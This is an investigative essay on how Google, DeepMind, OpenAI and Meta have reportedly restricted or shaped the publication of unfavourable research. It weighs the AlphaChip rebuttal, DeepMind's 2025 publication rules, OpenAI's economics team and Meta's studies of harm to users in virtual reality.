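Annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst lateness, and the reverse is true of the human layout. Cheng and colleagues found only a weak relation between proxy cost and final quality. The rank correlation was 0.40 with wire length and 0.09 with lateness, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. So if annealing wins on proxy cost, it is better at Google's chosen target but doesn't necessarily make a better chip.

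Goldie and colleagues had also objected to comparisons with commercial programs released years after their method, because those programs might have borrowed from it. The San Diego team therefore ran the 2019 version of Cadence's program on one chip. The layout it produced had wires about 13 percent shorter than AlphaChip's, but its timing was worse.

Pre-training did matter in one test, on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed to learn without it. Annealing still produced wires about 12 percent shorter by an early estimate, and took 10 hours compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

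Nobody outside Google can repeat the main experiment in the *Nature* paper, because it used blocks from Google's AI chips, whose designs are secret. AlphaChip may do better on those blocks than on public designs. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025.

### Nature's second look

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made the harshest published criticism. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he argued that the *Nature* paper left out critical steps of the method and most of the data needed to reproduce it. He also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They point out that he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" without disclosing it in his critique, and that he worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing tools. Goldie and her co-authors have at least as large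 a stake in the opposite conclusion. Markov's evidence came from the leaked paper and the 2023 assessment, so his article isn't a third independent test.

*Nature* added an editor's note in September 2023 saying it was investigating the paper, and it began a second round of peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote to them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Google released the pre-trained software in August 2024. The next month, the journal published an addendum clarifying the methods and removed the note.

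The journal's decision is evidence against fraud. It is weaker evidence that the software beats good alternatives, because checking a paper isn't the same as rerunning its experiments, and the updated San Diego results came out more than a year later. Patrick Madden, a chip-design academic at Binghamton University, told Reuters that at least one of the original peer reviewers had asked for results on standard tests. "Somehow, that never happened," he said. Google replied that a comparison with humans was more relevant.

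Google's other evidence is that it uses the software. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's 2020 AI chip, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google has little reason to put bad layouts into chips that cost billions to develop, so the software very probably works. But they don't compare it with annealing on those chips, and a method that needs less computing power might have done just as well.

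### Whether the rebuttal was right

"Stronger Baselines" has held up fairly well on its central point. A carefully written annealing program often matches or beats AlphaChip on public designs with far less computing, though usually not on timing. The paper's claim about RePlAce has held up less well because it depends on judging by wire length. Chatterjee's allegation of fraud remains unproven. Researchers can, in good faith, choose a weak comparison or leave out an awkward result they think is flawed.

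None of this shows that the draft's own numbers were correct. The San Diego team used different chips, newer code and a stronger version of annealing. The committee could have been right that Chatterjee's group ran the reinforcement learning badly, even if a better experiment later supported the draft's conclusion.

### Whether Google should have blocked it

The committee had to decide in early 2022, without the results of later tests. If its members sincerely thought the experiments were faulty, they had good reason to ask for new ones, whatever the truth about annealing. Likewise, a careful study can deserve publication even if it later turns out to be wrong.

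But the way Google made the decision is hard to defend. Orwant reported up to Dean, whose paper the draft criticized. Chatterjee says that he asked for an independent committee and that Jay Yagnik, who also reported to Dean, refused. Even an honest reviewer working under Dean would find it awkward to approve the draft.

Chatterjee also alleges that the *Nature* paper never went through Google's usual publication review before its authors submitted it in November 2020. Dean later objected that Gebru's paper had been rushed through the same review. Goldie and colleagues don't address the allegation in their reply. If it's true, Google waived the review for a favourable result and set up a special committee for the unfavourable one. That would be fairly strong evidence of a double standard, though from only one pair of papers, and the allegation is untested.

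Google could have let the draft go to outside peer reviewers and sent them the original team's scripts as a rebuttal. A company may reasonably decline to put its name to work it thinks is wrong, but Google's employees could not publish at all without its permission. For the nine months between the *Nature* paper and the leak, outside readers had little more than a rumour, which Yann LeCun of Meta repeated on Twitter, that the method compared less favourably with commercial tools than the paper claimed.

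## Google DeepMind's publication rules, 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report described rules for the whole laboratory, whereas the disputes over Gebru's and Chatterjee's work each centred on a single paper. Scientists alleged that DeepMind had blocked a paper in which Google's Gemini model did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

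The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Those it quoted were anonymous, which isn't surprising, since some British staff had contracts that, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, banned them from criticising Google for life.

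### What changed

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. DeepMind became famous for research that it shared widely, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research teams, and the combined laboratory increasingly organised its work around Google's Gemini AI models.

Google began restricting publication before the merger. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Jeff Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

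The Financial Times reported that by 2025, DeepMind researchers needed approval from several people to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like) also faced a six-month embargo. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes six months as the maximum delay, while ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* describes it as the minimum. ZDNet Korea also repeats a claim by insiders that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible.

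DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). According to a blog summary, Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind also said that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the changes spared researchers from wasting effort on work they could never release. DeepMind could publish that many papers and still block nearly everything on generative AI, because it also works on genomics, nuclear fusion and robotics.

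### Papers that would help competitors

Some of the papers that DeepMind reportedly held back described methods that a competitor could copy. OpenAI had already built its GPT models on the Transformer, a design that eight Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper. ChatGPT's success then caused a "code red" at Google. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, in a remark that Márquez repeats in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

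Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, has more or less confirmed this part. In January 2026 he said that because of commercial pressure some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). But he was talking about the industry's reluctance to give away ideas, and didn't say that anyone was hiding bad results.

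Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release a project as important as AlphaFold as readily under these rules. The reported embargo covered generative AI rather than biology, so her example may exaggerate the loss, but she is right that secrecy slows other researchers down.

Still, withholding a warning can mislead people about how well a product works. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, the public would have lost a useful invention, but nobody would have been misled in this way.

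### The Gemini paper

Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release studies showing Gemini's weaknesses against its rivals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* describes such work in general terms. ZDNet Korea and Joshua Berkowitz mention a specific paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with GPT-4. None of these accounts includes the paper's title, how much worse Gemini did, or any reply from DeepMind about the paper beyond its general defence of the rules.

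DeepMind may have had a legitimate reason to block the comparison. Test scores depend on how researchers word the questions and which version of each model they use, so a careless comparison can make either model look bad. Trade secrecy is a less convincing reason to withhold a table of scores. Anyone with access to both models can run a similar comparison, so the public probably lost less than it would from losing a study of data only Google can see, such as users' private conversations.

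Even a six-month embargo could have made such a comparison out of date. Google launched Gemini 2.5 in late March 2025. If DeepMind had embargoed a study of the previous Gemini at that time, the study would not have been published until that autumn.

### The ChatGPT paper

ITdaily reported that DeepMind blocked a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities because it might look hostile. According to ZDNet Korea, the concern was that it might look like retaliation. DeepMind responded that it handles such papers under a "responsible disclosure" policy, under which it gives the affected company a chance to fix the flaw before publication, and that it had released some security papers this way.

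That policy would explain a delay but not a permanent block. Both accounts could still be true if DeepMind usually followed the policy but made an exception for a paper that looked too aggressive.

This case makes it harder to argue that DeepMind was simply protecting Google's image, since managers with only that aim should have been happy to publicise OpenAI's flaws. They may have wanted to avoid controversy of any kind, and a paper that attacks a competitor can cause as much as one that criticises Gemini. If so, the decision on the Gemini paper is weaker evidence that DeepMind was trying to mislead customers.

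A less charitable explanation is that DeepMind's managers feared retaliation. If Google publishes flaws in ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers have more reason to publish flaws in Gemini, so both companies may do better by staying quiet about each other, even without an agreement. There is no direct evidence that the managers reasoned this way. If they did, it would be worse for the public than ordinary self-protection, because AI companies are unusually well equipped to find flaws in one another's models and would have a reason not to report them.

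### How a secrecy rule can hide bad news by accident

DeepMind could have designed its rules purely to protect trade secrets and still have ended up hiding unfavourable findings.

Suppose a team discovers that a chatbot often invents court cases, and traces the problem to one step in its training. A reviewer delays the paper because the explanation would help competitors, which also delays public knowledge of the problem. The reviewer could ask the authors to publish the error rate without the explanation, but they may prefer to wait because the explanation is the most interesting part of the paper.

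Requiring several approvals can also turn mild reluctance into a strong bias. Suppose a paper needs four people's consent, and each independently approves 95 percent of ordinary papers. About 81 percent of those papers get through (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). If each person is slightly more nervous about unfavourable papers and approves 85 percent of them, only about 52 percent get through, even though each person could truthfully say they approve the large majority of papers.

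Even a rule that treated good and bad news identically would skew what the public hears. If a company delays every paper that compares its model with a competitor's, its marketing staff can still publish the good scores in a product announcement, and they have no reason to include the bad ones.

Early vetting may do the most to keep unfavourable findings from being published, although DeepMind presents it as a kindness to researchers. Reviewers decide before anyone has a result, and researchers can anticipate the decision. According to ITdaily, one of the scientists told the Financial Times that being unable to publish kills a researcher's career, so an ambitious scientist has good reason to avoid subjects that the reviewers dislike. If scientists avoid those subjects, they won't produce unfavourable findings for DeepMind to suppress.

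### Two accounts under real names

Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind in March 2025, a few weeks before the Financial Times story. He had complained years earlier that Google's lawyers altered a paper. In *Career Update* (2025) he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He said he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through, "regardless of what the rules say".

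Carlini studies security flaws in AI models, which he thinks researchers should discuss openly by default. He wants scientific papers to be free of "the puff of a PR release" and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". This suggests that he objected to Google reshaping papers as well as withholding them, but he deliberately gave no details of his internal complaints. His statement came out before the newspaper's report, but he could have been one of the seven scientists, so the two accounts may not be independent. He was also leaving for Anthropic, a competitor, although he praised his colleagues and immediate managers at Google.

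Rohin Shah, who helps lead DeepMind's work on preventing severe harm from AI, gave a milder description that winter. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) conceded that the bureaucracy sometimes "tries to block things for silly reasons" and causes delays. He said his team appeals when something is important, and that this doesn't happen often to any one researcher. As rough evidence of productivity, he said DeepMind and Anthropic had published similar numbers of papers on the safety of highly advanced AI in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI fewer.

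Shah was trying to recruit people, so he had a reason to play down the problem, though he admitted that his count was a very crude measure. The two men may also have had different experiences. A team leader can appeal to senior executives more easily than most researchers can, and a paper about the dangers of future AI is less likely to upset a product team than one that shows how to break into a model already on sale. Neither account identifies an unfavourable finding that DeepMind suppressed.

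### The dispute at Meta

Researchers at Meta made similar complaints later in 2025. FAIR, Meta's fundamental research division, had begun requiring stricter internal review before releasing its work, according to six people who spoke to The Information. Some employees thought this limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down in September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

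LeCun had other reasons to be unhappy. Meta had made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratories, and LeCun rejected the kind of language model that most of the industry was relying on. The Decoder's account includes no response from Meta and no example of a paper that the company blocked or changed. The dispute is reasonable evidence that a second developer tightened its rules, but not that Meta used them to hide bad news.

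### Departures, reorganisation and paper counts

DeepMind had more trouble keeping its researchers after it tightened the rules. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks hiring, estimates that in the second quarter of 2023 about 12 researchers and advanced engineers joined DeepMind for each one who left, and that in the third quarter of 2026 about two did. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline "coincided" with the stricter publication rules.

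The figures show only that the two things happened over the same period. Zeki's comparison starts in the quarter when Google merged DeepMind with Brain, and competitors were growing quickly throughout. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the recent departures, including large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Staff also complained about delayed models and a public fight over defence contracts, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

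In the year to August 2026, 25 percent of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, where Carlini expected to be able to publish his security research. But 21 percent went to Meta, where researchers had been complaining about stricter review, so many of them probably had priorities other than freedom to publish. The best evidence that the rules drove anyone away is still what individuals have said about their own reasons. Carlini said he left because it was difficult to get papers approved, and ITdaily reports that this was also the direct reason some of the Financial Times' sources left.

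In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became its chairman. Dean left the same month to start a company. Nolan mentioned no change to the publication rules in his account of the reorganisation. In July, the Financial Times had reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote its main AlphaFold paper over the previous year, some of them to projects related to Gemini. Moving scientists to product work can reduce the number of papers even if reviewers approve everything they see, so a drop in publications wouldn't prove that the vetting caused it.

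The available counts are too crude to show such a drop. DeepMind's figure of "hundreds" of papers a year covers every subject. The Washington Post reported nearly 500 studies from Dean's department between 2019 and early 2023, but Dean had earlier claimed more than 200 papers on responsible AI alone in about a year. The two figures may count different things, and neither includes the papers that reviewers turned down.

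## OpenAI's policy and economic research, 2024–2025

Miles Brundage, a policy adviser who left OpenAI, wrote in October 2024 that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025 and reportedly wrote in a parting message that his team was drifting towards advocacy. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish evidence that AI could harm the economy. OpenAI responded that it had expanded its economic research. None of the reports identifies a study that OpenAI suppressed, so the best way to check the allegation is to look at what the company has published about jobs.

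### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years. He ran its policy research and then advised its executives and board on their readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He explained his departure in a blog post, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*.

He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its work "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He hadn't always agreed with the company's stance on publication review. He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but said that for him "the constraints have become too much."

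Brundage's complaint is credible partly because he had helped write the rules and accepted the need for them. It is also narrow, since he didn't say that OpenAI had buried or altered a finding and gave no example of a paper it had stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that he said OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. That is a little stronger than his post, in which he described trouble publishing on certain topics and didn't mention anyone dictating his conclusions.

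He had other reasons to leave. He lacked time for research he thought important, some of which he expected to have more influence if he did it outside the industry. He also felt he had done much of what he came to do. And he wanted to be less biased, because it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He said he couldn't easily tell which reason mattered most. The worry about bias may matter more to readers than the publishing limits, since it would apply even if OpenAI approved every paper he wrote.

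Brundage's post was mostly friendly. He recommended OpenAI as a place to work and said he hoped to publish another paper with the company. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

OpenAI then split up Brundage's team. A policy researcher who left afterwards told colleagues she was glad the company had supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy work, but no longer saw a place for herself to continue it there. The economists, who had been on Brundage's team until recently, moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's newly hired first chief economist. Cunningham worked in this group, so the two men's complaints concern related parts of the company but different problems.

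### The charge against the economics team

In December 2025, WIRED published *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that the story relied on four anonymous sources. They said at least two members of the economic research team had quit in frustration because OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on AI's harm to the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives the number of jobs AI might replace as an example of what the company was reluctant to publish.

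Cunningham, one of those who quit, wrote in his parting message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). The full message isn't public, so it's unclear whether he meant that the team had already given up on serious research or only that it was under pressure to do so.

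Another anonymous source, an economist who had previously worked with OpenAI, similarly alleged that the company was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. An outside economist would know the team's published papers well but might know less about the work it hadn't published. The economist may also have heard about the internal dispute from Cunningham's colleagues, in which case the two accounts aren't independent.

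The team's place in the company also caused concern. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, says Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who made his name in damage control for President Bill Clinton. According to DigiconAsia, Lehane also directs OpenAI's lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules.

A credible study showing that ChatGPT was putting people out of work would make that lobbying harder by giving states a reason to pass their own laws. As with DeepMind's early vetting, researchers might avoid the subject without anyone blocking a study. But this is only a conflict of interest, and many honest researchers have one. The arrangement may also have changed, since an undated OpenAI job advertisement titled *Economist* places a role on the team under finance.

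The Financial Times later connected Cunningham's exit to a wider dispute over OpenAI's priorities, in a story The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). In it, ten current and former employees said the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. People close to OpenAI said it often refused computing power to researchers outside the main language-model projects, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

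Most of that dispute was about what kind of AI to build and had little to do with hiding bad news. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left after executives turned down his requests for more staff and computing power to work on models that keep learning from new data. The case of Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, is more relevant. Two people said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" job of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone didn't comment, and The Irish Times doesn't mention any research of hers that the company held back.

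### OpenAI's reply

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal Slack message shortly after Cunningham left. He wrote that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. His view, he said, was "not that we shouldn't talk about them", but that people expected OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was putting AI into the world as well as researching it.

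This argument has some merit, since a company that discovers its product puts people out of work should do more than publish a paper about it.

It would be worrying, though, if researchers had to find a solution before they could publish the problem. Suppose the team finds that firms hire 8 percent fewer customer-service workers after they adopt ChatGPT. The economists might need a few months to check that number, but nobody knows how to find good new jobs for everyone affected. If the paper had to wait for a solution, it might never come out, and governments that could have helped find one wouldn't know it was needed. Kwon's quoted words don't impose such a rule, but a researcher with an awkward draft could reasonably take them as a hint.

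OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji. He said the team's "rigorous analysis" helped the public understand how AI was shaping the economy, including "where societal impacts or disruptions may arise". eWeek introduces this statement as a public denial that OpenAI suppressed research, but the passage it quotes contains no such denial.

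A research team can grow and become more selective at the same time. For example, if OpenAI's team used to publish four studies a year, two of them with worrying findings, and now publishes twelve, one of them with worrying findings, then OpenAI would be right that it publishes three times as much, and its critics would be right that it publishes half as much bad news.

By August 2026, Chatterji's team had roughly a dozen people and he wanted to hire more, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed to work on his team*. He listed AI's current impact on jobs among its main subjects and said he expected members to identify important problems themselves instead of following a predetermined agenda. This makes it less likely that OpenAI forbids the subject outright. But WIRED's sources had complained about what happens to the team's findings,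 and he was describing how it chooses what to study.

### From "advocacy arm" to "propaganda arm"

The accusation got stronger as other outlets repeated it. Landymore wrote in Futurism that Cunningham had described the team as acting like its employer's "propaganda arm". CleanTechnica published *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) a few days after WIRED's story. By January, NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAI'* (2026) had attributed the phrase "propaganda arm" to the internal memo that WIRED had cited.

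"Propaganda" suggests an intention to deceive, whereas an advocate may tell the truth and leave out whatever doesn't help, which is roughly what WIRED's sources alleged. All three outlets relied on WIRED, so they had no better information than WIRED did about what Cunningham wrote.

Capacity mistakenly reported that Cunningham, in his own message, accused OpenAI of hesitating to publish studies that cast AI in a negative light. In the fuller accounts, anonymous sources made that accusation, while the quotes from Cunningham are about the team's drift into advocacy. Readers of Capacity would think that a named insider had directly alleged suppression, which would be much stronger evidence than anonymous claims. Capacity also described OpenAI's leaders as silent about the departures, although Kwon and Friedlander had both responded to the concerns about the economics team.

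Similarly, Gizmodo quoted Brundage's line about constraints that had "become too much" as a sign that he found OpenAI's review too harsh, but left out that he thought some constraints were reasonable and had helped write them.

Cunningham has done little to draw further attention to the story. He now works at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, where he measures what they can do and studies whether AI could speed up its own development. His website lists his papers and talks and describes him simply as "ex-OpenAI". METR's *Tom Cunningham* mentions his research on how people use ChatGPT, but no disagreement with the company. He may want to avoid a public quarrel with a developer whose models his new employer tests, or he may feel that he has already said what he wanted to say to the people who needed to hear it. A contract probably doesn't explain his silence, because OpenAI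 said in 2024 that it was dropping non-disparagement clauses from its exit agreements.

### What OpenAI has published about jobs

OpenAI used to publish alarming research on how AI could affect jobs. In March 2023 its researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania released *GPTs are GPTs*, whose title is a pun on "general-purpose technologies" such as electricity. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model, with or without extra software, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. About 80 percent of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were.

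According to DigiconAsia, WIRED's sources alleged that OpenAI had since scaled back this kind of study. Still, *GPTs are GPTs* was only partly unfavourable. It didn't predict how many people would lose their jobs, and a customer could read its numbers as a sign that the product was useful almost everywhere.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much of white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. Whether or not Sacks was right, a developer can gain from predicting that AI will replace workers. A developer would find it much harder to gain from evidence that its own chatbot has already replaced them, so whether OpenAI publishes such evidence would be a better test of its openness.

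In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, OpenAI released *How People Use ChatGPT*. Landymore found the paper suspiciously glowing and wrote that OpenAI had presented it as proof that ChatGPT created economic value by raising productivity. But Cunningham and Chatterji were among its seven authors, and Cunningham still lists it among his working papers. The paper also reports that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53 percent to more than 70 percent, a result that a company promoting ChatGPT as a productivity tool might have preferred to omit.

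So Cunningham probably didn't think that everything the team published was propaganda. That doesn't show whether he was right about the team, because a researcher can be proud of one paper and unhappy that others were never published. This paper also couldn't have answered the question about jobs, because it recorded what people asked ChatGPT, which wouldn't reveal whether companies had stopped hiring junior copywriters, for example.

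OpenAI's survey of business users fits the charge better. The company reported in late 2025 that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. These were the workers' own estimates, and people are often bad at judging how long a task would have taken them without AI. The survey also reached only people who still had jobs, so if a firm used ChatGPT to save everyone an hour a day and then dismissed a tenth of its staff, the results would show the time saved but not the dismissals.

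OpenAI has discussed job losses more openly since WIRED's story. In April 2026 it published *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, which sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. The classification depends on more than which tasks AI can do. For example, a job may survive because customers want to deal with a person or because an institution needs someone to hold responsible. Lower costs may also raise demand so much that an industry hires more people.

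These corrections to *GPTs are GPTs* are sensible, since AI can do many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. They are also convenient for OpenAI because they make the same technology look less threatening. The company added that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern". That may well be right, but it would be easier to trust if OpenAI had shown that it would publish the opposite result. OpenAI released the framework under the heading "Global Affairs", the department that reportedly oversaw the economists.

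The accompanying report, OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, warned against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. It called the transition "a force we can shape, not simply observe", which sounds a lot like Kwon's memo. It also pointed to OpenAI's proposals for government policy. The lead researcher on those proposals told Hiner, in *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*, that society needed a rethink on the scale of the New Deal before the biggest disruptions began. OpenAI would be unlikely to commission such work if it were trying to keep quiet about job losses.

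Anthropic has gone further, at least in its policy proposals. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, these range from wage insurance now to regular payments resembling a universal basic income if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. The same newsletter describes an OpenAI study of how individuals, businesses and its own staff use its tools. Because proposals and usage figures are different kinds of work, this comparison doesn't show that Anthropic is more willing to publish unfavorable findings.

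In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists also list layoffs among the labour-market effects they are trying to track, and they promise to "inform, but not overclaim". This is good evidence that the subject isn't taboo, but a plan to measure layoffs doesn't replace a published number.

OpenAI still discusses the harm that AI could do to workers in these publications, which makes the strongest version of the charge hard to believe. The record fits reasonably well with a weaker version, in which the company is comfortable with forecasts, frameworks and policy ideas but more guarded about measurements that would tie particular losses to its own product. However, the record would look much the same if its economists had tried to measure such losses and found nothing clear.

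### Letting outsiders look

Economists outside OpenAI can study AI's effect on jobs with payroll records and government surveys. Gizmodo noted in its story on the dispute that early research already suggested AI was hurting people at the start of their careers. But outsiders can't see which tasks a business has handed over to ChatGPT, or whether it did so just before it stopped hiring. If OpenAI has withheld anything important, it is most likely research that uses its records of how businesses use ChatGPT.

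OpenAI has started to share some of its usage data. In a February 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*, Chatterji announced a database called Signals and promised "the actual data" on how people use AI. Its value will depend on how detailed the data is. A table of growing use in India, for example, wouldn't show whether call centres there are cutting staff.

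In June the company also launched the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside economists whose stated purpose is "rigorous external research" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI describes the programme as "independent inquiry", with support from its own economics team. However, the company selects the researchers, and a young economist who hopes to be invited back has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. The programme would be a good answer to Cunningham's complaint if participants can publish whatever they find without OpenAI's approval. Otherwise, they will face much the same problem as the economists on its staff.

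## Meta's studies of harm to its users

Meta has studied whether Facebook, Instagram and its virtual reality headsets harm users. These products are not AI models, but Meta also develops AI, and its AI researchers complained about stricter publication review in 2025. Leaks, lawsuits and a Senate hearing have also made public far more of Meta's internal correspondence about unfavourable findings than is usually available for an AI developer.

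In September 2025, six current and former researchers (four by some accounts) alleged that Meta's lawyers had blocked, edited and deleted research on children in virtual reality. In November, lawyers for American school districts alleged that Meta had abandoned a study called Project Mercury after it found that people felt better when they quit Facebook for a week. Meta called the virtual reality claims "nonsense" and said Project Mercury had failed for technical reasons. Juries found against Meta in two related cases in 2026, but neither verdict settles either dispute.

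### What the virtual reality researchers alleged

Meta's Quest headsets put the wearer inside a three-dimensional scene. In Horizon, Meta's social app, people appear as animated figures and talk to strangers. In 2022 Meta decided to open Horizon to 13- to 17-year-olds. It also lowered the minimum age for its headsets so that children aged 10 to 12 could use them.

The Washington Post published the researchers' allegations on 8 September 2025, and two of them testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* identifies them as Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, and Cayce Savage, from 2019 to 2023. Sattizahn later told the senators in written answers (*Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*) that the six researchers had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

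Ten senators from both parties described some of that material and quoted short passages from the documents in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). Some of the senators who chose the passages were promoting a bill to regulate companies like Meta, so the passages are weaker evidence than the complete documents would be.

According to the letter, Meta had a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking. Sattizahn wrote that lawyers reviewed this research at every stage. He said they rejected entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results, ruled out analyses that might make its products look harmful, and decided which colleagues could see a report. He also said they edited the results of nearly every report he produced after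 Meta's research was leaked in 2021.

According to the letter, the lawyers also barred researchers from asking teenagers anything that might lead to "dieting or body image concerns". Meta's legal staff reportedly cited "regulatory concerns" and the company's reputation, rather than the risk of upsetting vulnerable teenagers, which can be a good reason for such a rule.

Sattizahn said that after one of his studies linked virtual reality to emotional and psychological harm, particularly among women, a Meta lawyer told him to remove every survey question about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected that this would make the harm harder to prevent, he said, she answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." If he remembers this correctly, the lawyer knew that her instruction would make the research worse. But this is one man's account, and "have to" could refer to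 a legal duty as easily as to an order from her boss.

Hendrix (2025) quotes him in *Transcript* as telling the senators that the lawyers also threatened researchers' jobs and warned him that he might have to testify publicly if the research got out. The warning about testimony could have been honest advice, because researchers who document harm do end up in court, but a threat to someone's job would be much harder to defend.

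Savage's main example was a study she said she had proposed to improve Facebook's data on its users' ages. She said the company shut it down. American privacy law gives a company extra duties once it knows that a user is under 13, so identifying these children can raise its costs. Savage also said that removing them would reduce the number of active users Meta reports to its shareholders. Meta did have some figures on age. According to one document the senators cite, 57.5 percent of teenagers on Quest lied about their age.

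Savage told the senators that any child in a social space in virtual reality would come across something "very inappropriate". That was her estimate from experience, and the obvious way to check it would be a survey of the kind that the researchers say Meta prevented. Some of the researchers instead read reviews in Meta's own app store, where Horizon had the most complaints about underage users, sexual violence, gambling and paedophilia. People who write reviews aren't a fair sample of users, so the complaints can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

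The letter also alleges that Meta used attorney-client privilege to conceal research. Privilege lets a company keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court if their purpose is legal advice. If a researcher sends a study of bullying to a lawyer and labels it a request for advice, the company can later argue that it doesn't have to give the study to anyone suing it.

In August 2026, during a trial over several states' claims against Meta, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the company had wrongly redacted parts of a 2023 chat as privileged, because the lawyers in it had been giving business advice rather than legal advice, MLex (2026) reported. Another judge had earlier allowed the redactions, and a lawyer for Meta protested vigorously against the new ruling. The ruling doesn't show that Meta sent research to lawyers in order to hide it.

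### The deleted record from Germany

The most serious allegation is about research in Germany, where Meta had resumed selling its headsets in 2022 after a two-year ban over its treatment of user data. Sattizahn testified that he understood his task was to show that the headsets were safe. He said his team instead learned that children had received demands for sex acts and nude photos, and that Meta told the researchers to erase the evidence.

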